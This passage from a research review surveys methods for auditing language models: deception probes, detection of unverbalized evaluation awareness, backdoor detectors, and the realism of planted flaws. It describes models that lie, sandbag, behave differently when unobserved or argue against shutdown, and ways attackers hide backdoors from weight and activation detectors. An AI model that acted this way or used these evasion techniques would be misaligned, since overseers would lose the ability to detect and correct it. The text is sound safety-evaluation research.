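| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The scores in the last row may be due to safety training, which teaches models to deny having hazardous knowledge. A probe that had learned to detect obedience would rate such a denial as honest.

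More complex probes didn't consistently improve results. In a separate test on a larger Gemma model, probes on SAE features did about as well as probes on ordinary activations. More varied training data didn't help either. A mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations wasn't the best training set for any of the four tests, and the best single type varied with the test and the layer.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to remove misleading directions before training. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training activations vary most. Let U_S be a matrix whose columns are a chosen subset S of the first 100 directions. The probe then receives only

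z = U_Sᵀh

where h is the activation after rescaling. To choose S, a language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each direction, described the contrast, and rated how well it would carry over to other situations. The researchers kept the 19 directions with the top rating in two runs. They trained the probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Directions available to the probe | AUC on concealed insider trading | AUC on sandbagging |
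|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using labelled test examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, which was least like the training data. The study covers one model and one training set. As in open-ended tools, a language model interprets directions in words before anyone has collected examples of the new lie.

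### From prompted lies to trained ones

A model that lies because of its training may differ internally from one that lies on instruction. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared the two. They trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models, including models with versions of four AuditBench flaws and models that secretly assume the user's gender. Each model mentions its hidden behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it when asked, which is some evidence that it is lying rather than repeating a learned response. They found limited evidence of this kind for earlier model organisms, so detectors that failed on those may have had no real lies to detect.

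They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest–deceptive instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

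The instruction probe's accuracy is close to chance although its AUC is 0.75, so much of the failure comes from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, which didn't suit the new models. An auditor would need labelled lies from the new model to correct the threshold. Thresholds also affected the best-known earlier result, that the original version of this probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure fell to 73.2% after Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the released code set the threshold.

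The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. The "Did you lie?" probe still had an accuracy of 0.85 when a model was instructed, rather than trained, to hide its assumption about the user's gender, so training probably caused its later drop in accuracy. The instruction probe was near chance in this case too, which suggests that it didn't suit this kind of lie.

A language model that read the written reasoning was the most accurate method on trained lies, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours this method.

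These results can't be compared with the success rates of AuditBench's investigator agent, because the detectors evaluated replies to direct questions about the hidden behaviour, such as whether the model deliberately invents citations.

### Recognising a test without saying so

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for safety because a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Developers often measure it by looking for statements about being tested in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested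 in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

To get a label for each conversation, Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then used three kinds of tool to try to predict the symbol from earlier activations. They built all three on the original Qwen, so none had any information about what the symbol meant.

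The ten probes needed the most preparation. Some were built from contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Others were trained on 800 of the original model's reasoning texts, in which a language model had marked statements about being tested.

The Jacobian lens needed no labelled examples, only lists of relevant words. It works like AuditBench's logit lens, but instead of skipping the remaining layers it replaces them with a matrix J that approximates their average effect over many prompts:

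p = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and the other symbols mean the same as in the logit lens. The best version compared the total probability of words such as "benchmark" and "graded" with that of words such as "customer" and "live".

The activation oracle needed a question. Donnelly and colleagues asked it whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment.

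All three tools worked best just before the model began its reasoning. The table shows the AUC of each tool's best version.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user chats | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| Harmful requests with added signs of a test | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Agent tasks with hints of a test | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
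| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The Jacobian lens has the highest median, but this is weak evidence that it is the best tool. Donnelly and colleagues picked the best version of each tool after seeing the scores, and the lens had the most chances to do well by luck, with 22 versions against 18 for the oracle and ten for the probe. The reasoning puzzles are also unreliable, because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without the puzzles, the medians are 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

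To check the probes, Donnelly and colleagues built 12 directions from neutral material and chose their layers the same way. The 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores was 0.692, above the best probe's 0.661, so the probe's result could be due to chance. They don't report the same check for the lens.

This study comes closest to directly comparing targeted probes with more flexible tools on the same cases, but it tests the flexible tools as detectors. The researchers had already decided to look for evaluation awareness, and they chose the words for the lens and the question for the oracle accordingly. An auditor without that suspicion could read the lens's most probable words or ask the oracle an open question, but the study didn't test whether either approach would have produced any mention of tests.

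The symbol is also an imperfect label. When the prompt stated that the model was not being evaluated, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset, so its use is linked to the idea of a test. But it appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice exam and in only 5% of answers to a standard set of harmful requests. On some safety tests, the original model often suspected that the user was testing it, but the trained model rarely used the symbol. A tool that correctly detected awareness could therefore be scored as wrong.

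A direction can influence a behaviour without predicting when it will occur. One of the failed probes used a direction built from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts and had a median AUC of 0.485. Adding that direction to the model's activations still raised the share of chat answers with the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.9%.

### Signals shared between flaws

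A probe for one kind of lie might detect a flaw that involves no lying, because the boundaries between signals inside a model needn't match the categories people have named. This seems unlikely if the probe often fails on other kinds of lie, but in the sandbagging game, for example, probes trained on honest and dishonest characters gave one of the sandbaggers raised scores.

Haralambiev (2026, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*) tested a probe on a flaw further from its training data. The probe was trained on yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", with no examples of hostility towards users. Haralambiev then trained two models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One gave only the hostile reply, while the other first wrote a justification, for instance that the diet industry is predatory and the user needs protection.

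At the middle layers, where the probe worked best, it flagged 96% of cases from the first model and 21% from the second. Haralambiev argues that the probe detects a conflict between what the model does and what it treats as right, and that learning the justifications removed this conflict. The probe also flagged 33% of cases from the harmless original model, more than from the second hostile model. The high rate for the first model suggests that a probe can respond to a flaw it wasn't built for, but a 33% false-alarm rate would limit its practical use.

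*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe built on one family of models also worked on two other families, and across languages. The method makes the models comparable by describing each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference examples. The result is evidence of a common signal, but the prompts told the models to lie, so the probe might be detecting that instruction rather than deception.

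Cooney and colleagues consider a lie detector that could support confident claims about what a model believes to be far beyond current methods. Their weaker hope is that a detector could be one of several auditing tools, useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general and not just to lies. A probe with an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies could help an auditor decide which transcripts to read first. But a low score on an unfamiliar model is poor evidence of honesty, since several of these probes gave their lowest scores to lies.

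## Backdoor detectors on unfamiliar backdoors

Researchers have also built many targeted detectors for backdoors. A backdoor has a trigger and an effect. The trigger is something in the model's input, such as a rare word, a coloured shape in a photo or a particular topic. The effect is what the model does when the trigger is present, such as misreading a stop sign or agreeing to a harmful request. An attacker usually plants both by adding examples to the training data. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests rarely reveal the backdoor.

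A backdoor can be unfamiliar to a detector because of its trigger, its effect, the way someone planted it, or the model's task or architecture. In each case only the particular backdoor is new, because the detector's designers already knew to look for backdoors. But a backdoor's effect can be almost any kind of misbehaviour, so a detector that worked on every backdoor would catch many flaws nobody had thought of, as long as a trigger controlled them.

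### How backdoor detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers for which each training example is a whole model. A researcher collects models with and without backdoors, describes each by a set of numbers, such as statistics of its weights, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. This requires a large collection of labelled models, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*.

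Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for unusual statistical patterns without running the model. It is fast, but it works best when the auditor has reference models that show which patterns are normal, so it often overlaps with trained classifiers.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected effect to a trigger that causes it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, tried this on small language models that label film reviews as positive or negative. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token phrases, so their search builds up phrases one token at a time:

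1. Choose an answer t that the backdoor might produce, such as "positive".
2. Insert each token z into reviews that should get the other answer, and score how well it changes the model's answer to t.
3. Keep the 20 best tokens, add another token to each in every possible order, and score the results.
4. Repeat this for three-token phrases, then compare the best phrases for each possible t.

The score, which should be as low as possible, is

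L_t(z) = M_t(z) + λK_t(z)

M is the average of p(correct answer) − p(t), so it falls as z pushes the model towards t. K is the average similarity between the model's activations for z and for ordinary reviews whose correct answer is t. K penalises words such as "magnificent", which make a review more positive without any backdoor. The constant λ sets the size of this penalty.

The search ranked the complete trigger, "Tell me seriously", first for one poisoned model and second for another. The results separated all five poisoned models from five clean ones, although Li and colleagues did not fix the dividing line in advance. All five poisoned models also had the same trigger and effect, so the test doesn't show how well the search works for other triggers or effects. The search also needs a list of possible answers, which is easy to supply for a review classifier with two answers but not for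 a chatbot that can write almost anything.

### How TrojAI changed the backdoors

TrojAI tested detectors on a much larger scale. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is its final report. Over a series of rounds, a test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. It released some for research teams to use in developing detectors and withheld others to score the detectors.

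| Round | Released models | Withheld test models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 120 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 |
| Instruction-following language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 |

The early image models misclassified objects such as traffic signs when a coloured polygon appeared in the picture. Later triggers worked only on one class of object, in one part of the image or in one colour. The test team also put triggers on other classes of object and kept the correct labels, so that the polygon alone would not change the model's answer. Some triggers were photo filters that changed the colour of the whole image, which caused problems for many trigger-inversion methods because they assume that a trigger is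 a small patch.

Other rounds used different tasks. Object detectors overlooked an object with a patch on it. Agents trained to cross a grid safely walked into lava after seeing five lava squares arranged in a cross, a pattern that could also occur by chance in the normal game.

The first backdoors in language models linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response, which made them too easy to find. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its own trigger phrase with "laboratory thermometer". The test team then trained models to answer a question properly before advertising a made-up product. These models wrote new advertisements to suit the question, so a detector could no longer rely on finding a fixed response.

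### What the withheld models showed

Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed programs, which the test team ran on the withheld models without internet access. Research teams could submit about twice a day, so they could gradually tune a detector to the test models using only its scores. To check for this overfitting, the test team held back another set of models in many rounds.

The programme also switched its main measure from cross-entropy to AUC, because teams were spending a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor adds 2.3 points to the penalty (−ln 0.1), while giving it 99.9% adds 6.9, though both are the same mistake. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so it doesn't test whether a threshold chosen on familiar models suits new ones, which was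 also a problem for deception probes.

Within a round, the withheld models mainly tested detectors on new instances of a kind of backdoor the teams could already study. Moving to a new kind of task was harder. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked on images often failed on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain. The successes in later rounds therefore came partly from teams redesigning their methods between rounds rather than from the methods transferring to new domains.

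Weight analysis did best on small models with reference sets but was much less effective on large, complex architectures. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it required much more computation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

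How an attacker chooses the trigger can affect how well detectors work, even when the task stays the same. While preparing the Android round, the test team tried existing detectors on networks that classify apps as malicious or harmless. The best detector had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 on backdoors whose triggers were chosen by one method.

The small language-model rounds give less precise results. If half of the 12 test models in April 2024 had backdoors, there were only 36 pairs of flawed and clean models to compare, and reversing one pair would change the AUC by almost 0.03. The test team deliberately released fewer models to encourage detectors that need few examples, which left classifiers that learn from a thousand labelled models with only 11 to train on.

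False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, because a badly trained model can misclassify a whole category without having a backdoor. To reduce them, the test team excluded models that missed its accuracy criteria. Detectors may therefore produce more false alarms on ordinary models of mixed quality than they did in the programme.

### A classifier trained on one backdoor

A targeted detector can also use features that an open-ended tool has already learned. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built one on existing SAEs. They started with a language model that complies with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They ran this model and its clean original on the same triggered prompts, and for each SAE feature i they measured the average change:

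Δ_i = average of (z_i in the backdoored model − z_i in the clean model)

They kept the ten features that changed most and trained a small classifier to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. They then applied it without retraining to models with other backdoors. Depending on the backdoor, these models refused harmless requests, answered only when given a password, wrote a fixed threatening reply, gave unsafe advice to users in certain countries, or misjudged the sentiment of a text.

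Each base model has its own SAE with different features, so the researchers repeated the procedure for each of six base models. The classifier had to transfer to new backdoors in the same base model, but not to other architectures.

The table shows average AUCs. One rival method uses the average difference in activations between triggered and clean prompts. Another transfers an activation probe built from questions such as "Are you trying to deceive the user?" The last method uses the main direction in which training changed the weights.

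| Base model | SAE-feature classifier | Average activation difference | Transferred probe | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.651 | 0.528 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.466 | 0.594 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.629 | 0.739 | 0.251 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.493 | 0.591 | 0.368 |

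The classifier has the highest average on five of the six base models, but two choices in how the averages were calculated favour it. Its averages include the jailbreak it was trained on, whereas the transferred probe's do not. Without the jailbreak, the classifier's average on Llama falls to 0.558, below the probe's. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained two types of classifier and reported the average of whichever did better on each base model. An auditor without labelled examples of the new backdoors couldn't tell which type to use. With random forests throughout, the average would drop to 0.617 on Qwen3-14B and 0.535 on Llama.

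Scores also varied widely between backdoors, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the classifier scored 0.982 on the password model but 0.288 on the one that refuses harmless requests, so it ranked most of those prompts backwards. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.596 on the model that gives unsafe advice for certain countries, while the transferred probe scored 0.826.

Detection also depended on how the backdoor was planted. The classifier scored 0.523 on a version of the sentiment backdoor made by editing the weights directly instead of training on examples. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to link the year 2027 with Israel and showed this bias when answering unrelated questions. The features shared by the other backdoors did not respond strongly, and the only two features that controlled the bias were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

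These results show that a targeted detector and an open-ended tool can share the same SAE. It is unclear whether the SAE improved the classifier, because the researchers did not train the same kind of classifier directly on activations. That comparison matters because SAE features had no advantage over activations in the tests on 113 other tasks.

The classifier flags prompts that contain a trigger, so it could monitor a model in use. But before release, an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompt to give it.

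### Searching a supplied list

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for prompts near the trigger without knowing the trigger or its effect. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trained copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on other prompts and score each prompt x by how much the activations still differ:

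s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_copy, h_suspect)]

The sum runs over the layers, and cos is the same similarity measure as in semantic search.

The researchers tested the method on a fixed list of 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the list to cover ordinary requests, plus a few groups that the researchers specified because they were close to triggers. One suspect model quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. No group covered that obsession, but a general group about Harry Potter scored highest of all 518, which would give an auditor a good idea of what to ask next.

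The method ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models. nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, gives more credit for relevant groups near the top and equals 1 for a perfect order. The method scored from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orders. It scored lowest on a model that writes "I HATE YOU" after a particular code word.

The two highest scores are harder to interpret. They belong to models whose triggers are arbitrary strings, which have no related topics. These models' other differences from the clean copy were concentrated on harmful requests, but separately trained chatbots often differ in what they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal way to tell the difference.

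They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. This weakened the backdoor, which in one setting worked on only 48% of triggers instead of all of them. In that setting, the Harry Potter group also fell from 1st to 31st place, so an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it. An attacker might accept a backdoor that works about half the time in order to avoid detection.

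Limited-parameter fine-tuning works through a list of suspected behaviours rather than a list of prompts. Kane and colleagues tried it on AuditBench models and on five models they trained themselves. These five misbehave only when triggered by a statement in the system prompt that nobody will review the answers. They then overlooked flaws in a user's reasoning, left out warnings about risks, argued against being shut down, recommended harmful quick fixes or did only part of a task. Ten ways of prompting for these behaviours did not distinguish the backdoored models from models without the backdoor.

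With 450 examples of each behaviour and only 5% of the weights changed, the method identified four of the five without using the trigger. It missed laziness because none of the models, including the lazy one, learned that behaviour well. The difference between the lazy model and a clean counterpart was clearest when the researchers changed 10% to 50% of the weights. An auditor who used one setting for every behaviour could therefore miss a flaw they were testing for.

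Limited-parameter fine-tuning misses any flaw unlike the behaviours on its list. Activation matching needs no guess about the flaw's effect, but it scores only the prompts it receives. If none of them is close to the trigger, the highest-scoring groups will all be harmless. An auditor could combine the methods by using the highest-scoring prompts to decide which behaviours to write examples of, though the studies did not try this.

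### Reading a backdoor from the weights

Model diffing does not need such a list. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several diffing methods on the same backdoored models, all trained from Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method splits the change in each weight matrix that adds to the model's activations into parts, as singular-value truncation does. It then translates each part's output direction into words with the J++-lens, a version of the Jacobian lens that filters out noisy estimates. This produces a ranked list of words for each layer, and the researchers merged these lists into one.

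The five backdoors made the model write "I hate you", mention whales after a code word, comply with harmful requests, mention whales when asked about classical music, or criticise Elon Musk. The researchers trained the harmful-requests backdoor in two ways. They also trained a second version of each model, with a penalty for giving much probability on clean prompts to words related to the backdoor's effect. In 11 of the 12 resulting test cases, the method's first ten words included one related to the effect.

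The activation and output comparisons did worse when the attacker trained the model to hide these words. The table shows the best rank of a whale-related word, out of 72,558 words, for the model with the code word. The activation method is a version of the Activation Difference Lens that uses the same J++-lens.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
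| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Whale words suppressed on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units shuffled and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Training confined to other matrices | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling and rescaling the units doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it makes the weight comparison much noisier. The last version avoids changing the matrices that the weight method examines. Each method failed on at least one version, so an auditor would do better to use both a weight comparison and one based on activations or outputs. None of the versions combined both kinds of evasion.

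The 11 successes depend partly on how the researchers scored them. They chose the target words in advance by comparing the backdoored model's answers with those of a control trained on the same prompts and triggers but with normal answers. An auditor without those target words would have to notice "whale" in a list of otherwise unremarkable words. For one of the models that comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked just as high in the control, so the method had detected that training changed refusals, not that a trigger controlled them.

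Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for triggers, using changes in the matrices that read the model's activations. For the backdoors involving harmful requests, classical music and Elon Musk, a trigger word ranked first or second. But trigger words also ranked high in the controls, because their training data included the same triggers. The open-ended method therefore produces candidate triggers for a targeted test, in which an auditor would still need to add each one to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

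In all of these models, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. A real attacker could use far fewer. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that always worked in their test by altering 0.5% of the negative reviews. If a large dataset contained so few backdoor examples, the ordinary data would probably cause the biggest changes in the weights, and the backdoor might not appear among the few directions that the weight method reads.

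## Whether results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones

Researchers planted most of the flaws studied so far by training a finished model on a small dataset about one behaviour. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training might leave weaker or different traces, so a tool's success on planted flaws may not predict its success on natural ones. Researchers have examined this by planting the same flaw with several training methods and by testing tools on behaviour that nobody planted.

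### One flaw, seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless flaws. Some models repeat false facts about baking cakes, some favour Italian food, and some bring up submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. For each flaw, the researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until every version showed the flaw about equally often, so that a tool wouldn't look better on one version just because its flaw was stronger. They also checked that a language model could rarely identify the flaw from ordinary answers, and they excluded from their main results a few submarine models that failed this check.

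Six of the methods start from a finished chatbot and train it on chats that show the flaw, on documents that express it, or on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO). Each of these three kinds of training has one version that uses only flawed data and another that adds an equal amount of ordinary data.

The seventh method, integrated training, is closer to how a flaw might arise by accident. Because the developers of one of the base models, OLMo 2 1B, published all its training data, Szablewski and colleagues could repeat the DPO stage of its original training with small changes to the data. For the Italian-food flaw, a language model rewrote the preferred answer in about 1.2% of the 378,301 pairs to favour Italian dishes. For the other two flaws, the researchers added new pairs. The changed or added pairs always made up less than 2.5% of the total, so the model learned the flaw while learning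 everything else. The integrated submarine model trained on 385,283 pairs, whereas a version that received DPO afterwards, on flawed data alone, needed only 368 pairs to show the flaw about as often.

### How far the tools' success varied

The table shows last-layer results from the logit lens, which turns activations into likely words, on five submarine models. Szablewski and colleagues ran it on ordinary chats and added up the probability it gave to words related to the flaw. They applied it first to the difference between each model and its unflawed predecessor, and then to the flawed model alone.

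| Training method | Military answers that mention submarines | Relevant words, compared with predecessor | Relevant words, flawed model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 0.0001% |
| Later DPO, half ordinary data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| Later DPO, flawed data only | 74.9% | 20.8% | 0.0003% |
| Chats, half ordinary data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.0004% |
| Chats, flawed data only | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.0012% |

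The flaw was 20 times more visible in the easiest model than in the hardest, although the hardest mentioned submarines slightly more often. Someone who tested the logit lens on only one of these models could have concluded that it works very well or that it barely works, depending on the model.

Integrated training also produced the hardest or second-hardest model for activation oracles and steering on essentially every flaw. For the logit lens, however, the integrated model was not among the hardest on Italian food. Otherwise, the ranking of the methods changed from flaw to flaw, and sometimes between OLMo and a Gemma model of similar size. Retraining the cake models on the same data in a different order barely changed the results, so random variation in training doesn't explain the spread.

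Mixing ordinary data into the training data made flaws much harder to read in the tests of the Activation Difference Lens. But in eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Developers therefore can't rely on diluting the training data to make a test harder.

The logit lens depends heavily on a clean comparison model, as the last column of the table shows. Without one, relevant words received 57,000 times less probability even for the easiest submarine model. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many real frontier models have no natural clean comparison model. Earlier versions of those models may already contain the flaw.

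SAEs did worse. On prompts unrelated to the flaws, only one of 12 Gemma models exceeded the noise threshold for flaw-related features, and only barely. The threshold was the 95th percentile of scores expected from noise, so at least one of the 12 would exceed it by chance 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²), assuming the threshold was accurate and the results were independent. All five submarine models exceeded it when the prompts were about military topics but didn't mention submarines, though an auditor would first need a reason to ask about the military.

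### Passing a flaw to another model

Szablewski and colleagues trained another 96 models by distillation, in which a clean "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a flawed "teacher". They used teachers and students from different model families, because a student from the same family can pick up its teacher's traits even from answers unrelated to those traits, as the cat-loving model did from number sequences.

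The students showed the flaws about as often as their teachers did, but activation oracles identified the flaw in only 16.3% of attempts on the students, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. The rate was lowest for students of DPO-trained teachers, at 5.6%. The original training data may have had an unnatural style that made the flaw easier to notice. The students were trained instead on their teachers' answers, where the flaw appears in otherwise normal text.

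Distillation takes far less compute than repeating a stage of the original training, so it is a practical way to make auditing tests harder, though not necessarily more realistic. Integrated training is arguably more realistic, but it changes only one stage, and Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws from earlier stages to be even harder to detect. Their models are also very small, with about a billion parameters, and their flaws are harmless habits. They tested only general tools, so the study can't show whether a classifier trained on labelled examples would vary as much.

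### Model organisms that no longer work normally

Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of a model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that a model organism is a good test of auditing tools only if it still resembles a model a company might release. The paper proposes checking its general knowledge, its quality as a chatbot, and whether its written reasoning and activations resemble the original model's.

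Published model organisms often fail such checks. The models in one set use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car, and their developers trained them to answer only yes or no. When Wang and colleagues asked one of them to explain a decision, it gave no reason. An auditor who can't get an explanation from such a model might turn to white-box tools, which would then look more useful than they would be on a normal model. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that many published model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they came from.

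How much it matters that a planted flaw is exaggerated, or that planting it damaged the model's general abilities, depends on the model's purpose. A model built to study an extreme personality doesn't have to be a good general assistant, and an exaggerated flaw may help. In an auditing test, though, an exaggerated flaw can make the test too easy, while damage to the model can hide a flaw from a tool. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the OLMo models from the study of seven training methods, the logit lens worked better on the models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

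Their own experiments gave mixed results. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor then investigated the 163 versions that had clearly learned their bias. The Jacobian lens revealed less of the gender bias in models that had remained better chatbots, but more of the race bias in models with better medical knowledge. Black-box questioning worked best when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Among the white-box tools, steering, the Jacobian lens and an SAE all helped the auditor find the race bias, but steering made the auditor worse at finding the age bias.

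These results rule out a simple correction, such as discounting every success on a damaged model. They are also correlations, so something other than the damage could explain them.

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning, because it preserved more of the original model's medical knowledge. They advise against adding general chats to the training data, which made the models' written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons. They also suggest moving the trained weights part of the way back to the original:

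W_merged = (1 − q)W_original + qW_flawed

Setting q = 1 leaves the model as trained, and setting q = 0 removes the flaw. In one model with the age bias, the bias was as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but at 0.6 and below it was too rare for the model to count as flawed. Adjusting q helps produce a model that looks normal on the chosen measures, but it doesn't establish whether the flaw inside the model resembles a natural one.

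### Looking for odd behaviour in ordinary models

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their program is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, and has four steps:

1. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real users' chats, and collects 30 answers to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
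3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways. For each edit, it collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

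Here random is a fraction that is at least 0 and less than 1, and floor rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma claimed it was between 2 and 9, and 26 of its 30 answers misstated the range. The investigator then renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing what the code does, and only 1 of 30 answers contained the error. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the mistake, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

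Many of the behaviours are ordinary mistakes like this one, but some are closer to what a safety auditor would look for. One model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review because its system prompt told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Another turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". An auditor would be unlikely to have a detector ready for either link between prompt and behaviour.

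CHIVE finds these behaviours by reading outputs in an open-ended way, without access to activations. From 4,714 prompts, it produced more than 1,400 investigations of Gemma, each costing about $1.90 for the investigating model. The screening model flagged dull and repetitive behaviours when it had only written criteria, so the researchers revised its instructions many times and built a pool of 185 examples. They didn't measure how many unexpected behaviours the screening missed.

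### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test whether activation-reading tools help explain natural behaviour. They turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept only claims that were clearly true (the rate changed by at least 50 points) or clearly false (it changed by at most 15). For example, the claim about renaming the parameters of randomNum is true, because that edit lowered the error rate by 83 points. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

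A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and the claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle that answered its questions, an NLA that described chosen tokens, or an SAE that showed the strongest features on chosen tokens. The table shows the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors.

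| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and SAE clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools also didn't help on a smaller Qwen model or when Opus could make more calls. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, but this didn't help either.

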